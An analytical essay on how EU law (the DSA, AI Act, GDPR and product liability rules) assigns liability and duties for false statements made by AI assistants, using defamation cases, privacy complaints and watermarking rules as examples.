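In a 2025 copyright case, a Munich court held that the operator of a language model controls its outputs and is liable for infringements in them (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but asking an ordinary question with a simple prompt is not enough. An appeal was pending when the Gesetze Bayern database published the ruling.

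The argument for protection under Article 6 is stronger when the user supplies the falsehood, for example by typing a false accusation against a rival and asking ChatGPT to turn it into a leaflet. OpenAI could plausibly invoke Article 6 for the accusation, but not for a court date that the model makes up and adds to the leaflet.

A second defence is that the false statement came from a web page the assistant retrieved, such as a newspaper report. This works best for a marked quotation with a link. It works less well for a paraphrase, because the model may drop the word "alleged" and present a suspicion as fact. It does not work for claims that appear in none of the pages, as in Munich and Aachen, or for answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. According to a figure cited by Lorente and Gardhouse, ChatGPT uses web search for 46% of its queries, so this defence would be unavailable for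 more than half.

Even when an assistant quotes a newspaper accurately, the quotation may fall outside the wording of Article 6, because the newspaper is not obviously a "recipient" of the assistant's service. Recital 77 does not count the owners of indexed websites as active recipients of a search engine. Ordinary search engines have the same problem with their links, and German courts have dealt with it in national case law by requiring a search engine to act only after it receives a specific notice of an obvious violation. Their reasons are that a search engine cannot check the whole web and that people could hardly use the internet without one.

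A third defence is that the summary is another form of ranking. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) points out that search engines have long selected and organised information automatically, and questions whether writing the result as prose should change who is responsible. It also warns that treating every answer as the provider's own statement could lead to overly restrictive moderation.

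The Munich court distinguished AI summaries from ranked lists, which contain statements by other people whom a victim can sue. When a summary combines two harmless pages into a false accusation, neither page's author has made that accusation, so the victim could have no one to sue if the search engine were not liable. The court also noted that Google had not substantiated its claim that liability would make AI in search impossible. The warning about restrictive moderation is reasonable, but it better supports limiting what a provider must do after a complaint than exempting the provider from liability altogether.

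### Search engine duties without the exemption

The DSA's duties do not depend on liability, so a provider can owe all the duties of a very large search engine and still have no exemption from liability for its answers. Google Search is a designated search engine, but a Munich court denied Google the protection of Article 6 for an AI Overview. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine likewise gives OpenAI no protection for fabricated statements in ChatGPT's answers.

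The exemption can still cover other material on the same service. If a user uploads a defamatory document to a public custom GPT, OpenAI may be exempt for storing the document but responsible for a new accusation that the model adds. Companies and claimants can therefore both accept that an assistant is a search engine and still dispute liability. Google, for example, conceded nothing about who makes the statements in AI Overviews when it told AGCOM that they were a function of Search.

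### How far a provider resembles a publisher

If the answers are the provider's own statements, the provider resembles a publisher in some ways. But it has less control than a publisher over each statement and more control over the system that produces them.

| | Newspaper publisher | Social network | Assistant's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the statement | Its journalists | A user | Its model |
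| Whether staff see it before readers do | Yes | Usually not | No |
| What the company controls | Each article | Rules, ranking and removal | Training, sources, instructions and filters |
| How it corrects an error | It publishes a correction | It removes the post | It changes the system and checks whether the error returns |

An editor can call a witness to check a doubtful claim before printing an article, but no provider could check every answer its assistant gives. If an assistant gave ten million answers a day and each took five minutes to check, the provider would need about 104,000 people working eight-hour days. A rule that presumed providers made such checks would therefore amount to a ban on assistants.

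A provider can also prevent and correct errors in ways that an editor cannot. A newspaper cannot change the copies it has sold or make sure that its journalists never repeat a mistake. The clinic in Hamm stopped a group of false answers with two technical changes. In the Aachen case, a program could have checked whether the physician's name appeared in the cited articles. These are reasons to judge a provider by how it designs and corrects its system and how it responds to complaints.

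The *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) reflects EU law's narrow idea of a publisher. It defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications in order to provide a media service. Choosing training data and search sources is quite different from that. Article 18 gives media outlets extra protection on very large platforms, such as a chance to reply before a platform restricts their content. To get this protection, an outlet must declare, among other things, that any AI-generated content it provides is subject to human review or editorial control. An assistant's provider could not truthfully declare this, because no one reviews the answers before users see them.

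A provider's lack of editorial responsibility for its model's text does not by itself mean that it should not answer for that text. Recital 18 of the DSA, which excludes the provider's own information from the liability exemptions, mentions editorial responsibility only as one example. It would also be odd for a company to gain more protection by checking less.

The Munich court considered a middle position, in which Google would have to check an overview only after someone had reported it. It did not need to decide this, because the publisher had reported the overview twice, but it did decide that the duty would not be limited to obvious violations. Google can compare its summary with the pages it used without contacting whoever wrote them, whereas it cannot easily investigate whether a stranger's website is accurate.

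This standard seems reasonable for answers based on retrieved pages. It is harder to apply when the model answered without a search, because there is no page to compare the answer with. The provider would then have to look for evidence itself or stop the model from making the claim. Victims must also find out about an answer before they can report it. The physician in Aachen learned of the accusation only because a colleague noticed it.

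### False personal data

Data protection law gives individuals another way to act against false statements. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and lets people demand correction or erasure. The error need not be insulting, so a wrong date of birth is enough. Companies cannot use these rights, so the Munich court left the GDPR aside in the publisher's case.

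The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rights against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had said that it could not correct the date in the model and could block it only by also filtering out other information about the person. The case went to the Irish authority, which was still handling it in March 2025.

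That month noyb filed a second complaint in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once it began to search the web for information about people. Noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model and asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to remove the data.

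The two complaints raise the technical question of whether a model itself contains personal data, which courts have not settled. A model has no entry for Holmen that somebody could edit. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, although their outputs can contain it. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said the answer depends on the model. A reliable filter may be enough if only the output contains personal data, but the provider may have to retrain the model if the model contains it too.

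The liability exemption is unlikely to block such claims. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case against the online marketplace operator Russmedia, that a company cannot use the older hosting exemption to escape its GDPR duties. The same reasoning probably applies to the DSA's exemption.

But the accuracy principle protects people only from false data about themselves. If ChatGPT gives a voter 20 May as the registration deadline when it is 13 May, the principle does not apply, because the date is not personal data.

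### Product liability and the withdrawn directive

The EU's 2024 *Product Liability Directive* makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when not at fault. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. Providers release new models often, so the new rules should soon cover most assistants in use, although parties may dispute when an update counts as a new product.

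Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally.

Financial losses count if they result from such damage, for example when an injured person cannot work. Neither a financial loss nor a violation of privacy is enough on its own.

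If an assistant tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine and the patient suffers liver damage, the directive covers the injury, but the provider can argue that a false sentence is not a defective product. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper, *Kronen Zeitung*, had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

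The patient could reply that the defect is in the software. An assistant's purpose is to produce answers, so one that regularly recommends dangerous doses lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, whereas a newspaper's paper and ink work properly whatever the article says. This distinction is convincing, particularly for a product sold as a health adviser, but no court has had the chance to apply the new directive to it. The directive would also make the case easier to prove, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

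The European Commission proposed a second law, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output, and it would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants outside product liability therefore still depend on 27 national laws with different rules of proof.

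The proposal would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating a new right to accurate information. Its withdrawal therefore matters to someone like the physician in Aachen, who wants damages and needs evidence of how the system works, but makes little difference to a voter who was given a wrong deadline.

### Falsehoods that defame nobody

Most false answers about elections or vaccines fall between these laws, because they are not about a particular person or company.

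| False answer | Who might have a claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A named doctor has a criminal conviction | The doctor, under defamation or data protection law | Finding out about private answers |
| A named company cheats its customers | The company, under laws protecting its reputation | Proving fault if it wants damages |
| A clinic's doctors are specialists | A consumer association, under unfair competition law | The answer must serve a commercial purpose |
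| A dangerous dose of medicine is safe | An injured patient, under product liability law | The status of information as a product |
| A recommended vaccine causes infertility | Possibly someone who avoids it and falls ill | The same, and proving that the answer caused the illness |
| Voter registration closes a week later than it does | Nobody, in most cases | The voter loses a vote, but suffers no injury to body, property or reputation |

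A vaccine manufacturer might sue if an answer named its product and damaged its business. Competition law could offer another route in some cases. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the Frankfurt regional court considers that false AI texts in search can unlawfully impede competitors under certain conditions. But these routes protect sales, and a false claim about vaccination in general may harm far more people and give no company a strong case.

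The voter could also try Article 54 of the DSA, which lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a provider's breach of the regulation. The voter would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take adequate measures against election errors, that better measures would have prevented this error, and that a lost vote is damage that money can compensate. Proving the first point might require internal test results that the voter cannot obtain, and few people would start such a case over one missed election.

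Consumer associations may have a better chance, because they can go to court without having suffered damage, as one did in the Hamm case. EU law also allows representative actions for breaches of the DSA that harm consumers' collective interests. An association could collect a few hundred wrong answers about voting and ask a court to order better safeguards. It is uncertain whether a national court would judge the measures a very large search engine takes under Articles 34 and 35, since the Commission is the only regulator that can enforce those duties. The association could not rely on these articles against an assistant below the threshold.

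### A legal duty to tell the truth

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, then all at the Oxford Internet Institute, proposes a way to fill this gap. It addresses "careless speech", their term for confident and plausible answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. One such answer may do little harm, but they argue that over time many of them can degrade science, education and the shared facts of a democratic society.

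Wachter and two colleagues found that EU law contains only limited duties to tell the truth, each confined to particular sectors. They therefore propose such a duty for providers of language models, drawing on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries. They want open, democratic processes to help decide how models should be aligned with the truth, so that companies do not decide this alone. They also rely on a German judgment from 2013 that held Google responsible for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The Munich court used the same judgment 13 years later and went further, because an AI Overview gives an answer, while autocomplete only suggests a question.

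The main objection is that freedom of expression also protects false statements. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a lawyer whom Ukraine had convicted for passing on copies of a forged newspaper during an election. The newspaper falsely reported that the president, who was a candidate, had died. The Court held that freedom of expression does not prohibit people from passing on information even if they strongly suspect that it is untrue. A general duty of truth would also require someone to decide what is true, and a government could use that power against its critics. Providers might also respond to such a duty, as they might to fines under the DSA, by avoiding disputed subjects.

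A provider's claim to free expression is weaker than the lawyer's. The Munich court gave Google's interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the statement and no person had formed the opinion in it. The court also regarded the overview mainly as a business activity. That seems right for an invented accusation, which nobody at Google wanted to make. But users also have a right to receive information, including unpopular opinions and scientific claims that may later prove correct, so the objection remains serious for questions such as whether a government handled a pandemic well.

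It carries much less weight for a registration deadline, which an electoral authority can confirm. A narrow duty could cover facts like this, and perhaps official safety information such as maximum doses of medicines. It should require only reasonable care, because no provider can guarantee that every answer is right. Reasonable care could mean consulting the official source, telling users when none is available, and correcting a reported error within a few days, or within hours if an election is close.

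Someone would also need the right to enforce this duty. Individual voters have little reason to sue and may never learn that an assistant gave them a wrong date. An electoral authority knows the correct date and could test several assistants in an afternoon. If the law gave it the standing to sue that consumer associations already have, it could demand a correction and, if the provider refused, seek an urgent court order before registration closed.

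## What the AI Act adds and leaves out

The AI Act applies to an assistant regardless of whether it is an intermediary service or how few users it has. It therefore covers ChatGPT with search switched off and small assistants that have few or no duties under the DSA. But it contains no general requirement that an assistant's answers be true.

The AI Act sets accuracy requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They will probably never apply to an assistant that tells a voter the wrong registration deadline because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, many typical uses of chatbots are not on the Act's high-risk lists.

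Two other parts of the Act are more relevant to disinformation from AI assistants. Article 50 requires companies to disclose that content comes from an AI system. Articles 53 and 55 apply to companies that develop general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and power assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

### Disclosure under Article 50

Article 50 distinguishes between providers and deployers. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT because it develops the system and offers it under its own name. A newspaper that uses ChatGPT to write articles is a deployer. The table lists the duties relevant to falsehoods, based on the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 50*.

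| Duty | Who owes it | Main exception | What it would reveal about a wrong deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | Cases where this is obvious | That an AI system is answering |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format | Provider | Help with standard editing | That an AI system produced the text, if software can detect the mark |
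| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | A lighter duty for art and satire | Nothing, because a written date is not a deepfake |
| Disclose generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility | That an AI system wrote the article |

People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. If someone asks ChatGPT for a fake report about a postponed election and posts it on a personal account, Article 50 does not require a label. A platform that only distributes such material is not a deployer either, as the European Commission explains in its 2026 *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The guidelines encourage platforms to preserve existing marks but do not require them to.

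Article 50 comes closest to addressing accuracy in its exception for reviewed text. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that the reviewer must examine the substance of the text, not just correct the spelling. Editorial control includes checking facts and sources. A publisher can therefore either check a generated article about voter registration or label it. If it labels the article without checking it, publishing a wrong deadline does not breach Article 50.

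### The code on marking and its signatories

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026), which independent experts drafted, explains how companies can meet these duties. The first of its two sections covers marking and detection by providers, and the second covers deployers' labels for deepfakes and published text.

Under Section 1, images, audio, video and text in files that can carry metadata generally need both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Ordinary text, such as an answer in a chat window, needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. Providers must also offer a free tool for detecting their marks, but providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge some heavy users.

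About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). By 18 November, 266 had signed. Of these, 103 had signed Section 1 and 219 had signed Section 2, so 56 had signed both. Section 1's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor Perplexity was on the November list.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral were not on the 2025 list of signatories to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. The transparency code probably attracted them because it helps them comply with the AI Act, which binds them anyway. Companies that don't sign it must demonstrate compliance in other ways and may receive more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Signatories to the transparency code must accept a whole section, whereas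 signatories to the disinformation code can leave out individual measures.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, but the other duties had no transition period. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Google signed the AI Act's Code of Practice with reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to get the context they need. The concern is reasonable for visible labels, but less so for watermarks, which only software detects.

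### What a watermark can tell a voter

One common way to watermark text is to influence the model's choice of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before the model chooses each token, the system uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two halves. It makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half, and a detector with the key counts how many tokens came from that half.

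Suppose 65% of the tokens in a watermarked text come from the favoured half, compared with 50% in unwatermarked text. A watermarked text of 200 tokens would then contain about 130 favoured tokens, and fewer than one in 10,000 unwatermarked texts of that length would reach that number by chance. A watermarked text of 20 tokens would contain about 13, which about one in eight unwatermarked texts of that length would reach by chance. This is why the code exempts "very short text" but requires a watermark in ordinary text of more than 200 tokens. Even for longer text, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, because the results can mislead.

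The sentence "Registration closes on 20 May" is far too short to watermark reliably. The date alone might fall outside the marking duty, because the Commission excludes short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters.

A longer answer that also explained how to register would have a watermark, but the voter couldn't use the watermark to judge whether the date was right. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 long answers about registration and 100 of them contain a wrong deadline. All 1,000 have the watermark, so an answer with a watermark has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as before anyone checked for it. A visible "AI-generated" label would be no more useful to someone who chose to ask an AI system.

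An AI label is more informative when people do not know who wrote a text, but Article 50 often does not require one in that case either. If the voter copies the sentence with the wrong date into a family group chat, it is too short for a watermark, and the voter has no duty to label a private message. The relatives then see no warning about the date and no sign that it came from an AI system.

Watermarks can still be useful as evidence. Under the code, people with access to a detector can download a digitally signed result. If ChatGPT wrote a long, false account of someone's criminal record and OpenAI disputed that ChatGPT had written it, a journalist with a copy of the text could use the detector to help show where it came from. The journalist would still have to show that the account was false.

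### What developers of general-purpose models must assess

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build products with them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. These requirements may help the maker of a small assistant understand a model's limits, but Article 53 does not require anyone to measure how often the model is wrong.

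Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the Commission can also classify models below that level. User numbers do not decide the classification, so Anthropic can have duties under Article 55 even though Claude is not a designated service under the DSA.

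The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how developers can comply. It names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess, as Hacker and colleagues report:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Harmful manipulation is the only listed risk that clearly covers disinformation. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions the danger to democratic processes. A model that persuaded thousands of voters in long conversations that an election was rigged would fit this description, but a model that invents a registration deadline would not, because the error is not strategic.

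Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They consider five broad types, which concern public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which risks are systemic for their model. The code lists hallucination among the model tendencies to consider in this process. OpenAI therefore has to consider hallucination, but it could conclude that the risk is not systemic and skip the full assessment, which it must carry out for cyberattacks.

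Hacker and colleagues describe hallucination as a potential systemic risk that the code requires developers to assess and mitigate. But they doubt that developers and the Commission will give it much attention in practice, because the code focuses on the four named risks. Their doubt seems justified, since a company has little reason to volunteer for a full assessment of a risk it may classify as less serious.

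Companies' own safety frameworks differ on persuasion. In April 2025, three months before the code appeared, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would address the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Both decisions concerned a model's ability to change people's minds rather than factual errors such as wrong dates.

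### Why hallucination fits the AI Act's definition poorly

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues discuss several meanings of "specific". If a kind of risk had to be absent from older models, very few risks would qualify, because older models can also hallucinate or help with cyberattacks. If the word covered every risk from abilities that older models share, such as writing text, hallucination would easily qualify.

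They would prefer a broad definition but conclude that the law requires the risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons can meet this test, because a better model may give an attacker much more useful advice. Hallucination usually does not, because newer models tend to hallucinate less. One study they cite found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the definition depends on the direction of the change.

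A more advanced model that makes fewer errors could still pose a greater overall risk if those errors were more convincing. Hacker and colleagues see this as a "narrow road" to covering hallucination. A regulator would need evidence that users believe the newer model's errors often enough to outweigh the drop in its error rate. Outside tests rarely provide such evidence.

The definition also requires a significant impact on the EU market, a condition the DSA does not have. Someone who misses a voter registration deadline loses their vote, but this has no obvious economic effect. Hacker and colleagues argue for a broad meaning of "market" that includes the fundamental rights on which its legal order rests. That result would be sensible, but it stretches the meaning of the word considerably.

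The duties in Article 55 concern the model rather than the finished assistant, so even a thorough assessment of the model would miss many errors. Most of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified began with the search results. OpenAI could test a model carefully in isolation and learn little about how often ChatGPT retrieves an outdated page about voting.

### How the two laws connect

Recital 118 of the AI Act places models embedded in designated services under the DSA's risk-management rules. Under the recital, authorities should presume that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties unless "significant systemic risks" that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

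The presumption should usually hold for false answers about elections, because Article 34 of the DSA already covers them. The AI Act therefore adds little to what Google must do about election errors in AI Overviews. It matters more for risks such as loss of control, which the DSA was not written to address. The presumption should not remove the marking duty in Article 50 of the AI Act, because marking is separate from managing systemic risks.

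The arrangement depends on good assessments under the DSA. If Google's short published section on AI Overviews were enough to satisfy the DSA, the presumption would let the same thin assessment count under the AI Act too. Hacker and colleagues therefore propose a combined analysis of how AI changes the platform's risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and which risks arise only when the two are combined.

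ChatGPT fits the recital's wording awkwardly because it is a designated service rather than a component of one. The European Union dealt with this in the Digital Omnibus, five weeks before the designation. Recital 32 of the Omnibus covers AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated service, and makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the AI Act, can still investigate breaches of that law afterwards.

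The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising two kinds of AI systems under the AI Act. The first is systems that are, or are part of, a designated service. The second is most systems developed by the same company as their underlying model, or by another company in the same corporate group.

| Assistant | Who enforces Article 50 | Who enforces the duties for the model | Who enforces Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA |
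|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI Office | AI Office | Commission, from January 2027 |
| Copilot Search in Bing | AI Office | AI Office | Commission |
| Claude | AI Office | AI Office | Nobody, as the duties do not apply |
| A small assistant built on another company's model | A national authority | AI Office, against the model's developer | Nobody, as the duties do not apply |

The AI Office supervises Microsoft's separate Copilot app if it runs on a Microsoft model. If it runs on an OpenAI model, a national authority probably supervises it, unless the Commission designates the app under the DSA.

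The AI Office can demand information, inspect a company's premises, order access to its AI systems, and impose fines and daily penalties. The Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began to apply. These powers would be enough to find out how often an assistant misleads voters, but the AI Office can use them only in connection with a duty in the AI Act.

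Recital 32 may make cooperation harder, because the Commission may use information it obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. For example, if the AI Office investigated a model for harmful manipulation and found figures showing that ChatGPT gave wrong voting dates in Estonian, the officials who enforce the DSA would need OpenAI's consent to use those figures against it. Without consent, they could request the same information under the DSA, but only if they knew what to ask for.

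The AI Act improves on the DSA by setting a deadline for responding to national authorities. If an authority gives the AI Office good reasons to suspect a breach, the Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. The DSA sets no such deadline for AGCOM's referral. However, the AI Act requires the Office to explain its decision only to the authorities, not to the public.

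### One wrong date under both laws

The table shows how the two laws would apply if an assistant told a voter that registration closes on 20 May when the deadline is 13 May. It covers ChatGPT with search after January 2027 first, then a small assistant built on another company's model.

| Question | ChatGPT with search | Small assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company tell the voter that an AI system is answering? | Only if this is not obvious | Only if this is not obvious |
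| Must the answer have a watermark? | No, under the code it is too short | No, under the code it is too short |
| Must anyone label it as published text? | No, it is a private answer | No, it is a private answer |
| Must anyone assess the model's systemic risks? | OpenAI, but wrong dates are not one of the four named risks | The model's developer, if the model has systemic risk, with the same limitation |
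| Must anyone assess the effect of such errors on elections? | OpenAI, under Article 34 of the DSA | Nobody |
| Must anyone reduce the risk of such errors? | OpenAI, under Article 35 of the DSA | Nobody |
| Must anyone correct this particular answer? | Nobody | Nobody |

Neither law requires anything more for the small assistant once the voter knows that an AI system is answering and the model's developer has assessed the risks it considers systemic. The company can comply with both laws without checking the voting dates its assistant gives, and this would still be true if the assistant grew to 44 million monthly users in the EU.

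The duties go further for ChatGPT, but if OpenAI found that 20,000 people had received the wrong date, neither the Digital Services Act (DSA) nor the AI Act would expressly require it to tell them. The Commission could argue that notifying them was a reasonable measure under Article 35 of the DSA, particularly if voter registration was still open, but OpenAI could choose to correct only future answers.

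OpenAI might be able to contact those voters fairly easily. It stores many conversations and could add a correction to the ones that contain the error, whereas a newspaper rarely knows who read a mistaken article. OpenAI would have to search private conversations to find the error, which is a good reason to set strict limits on how it searches. A voter who returned to a corrected conversation on 10 May would still have three days to register.
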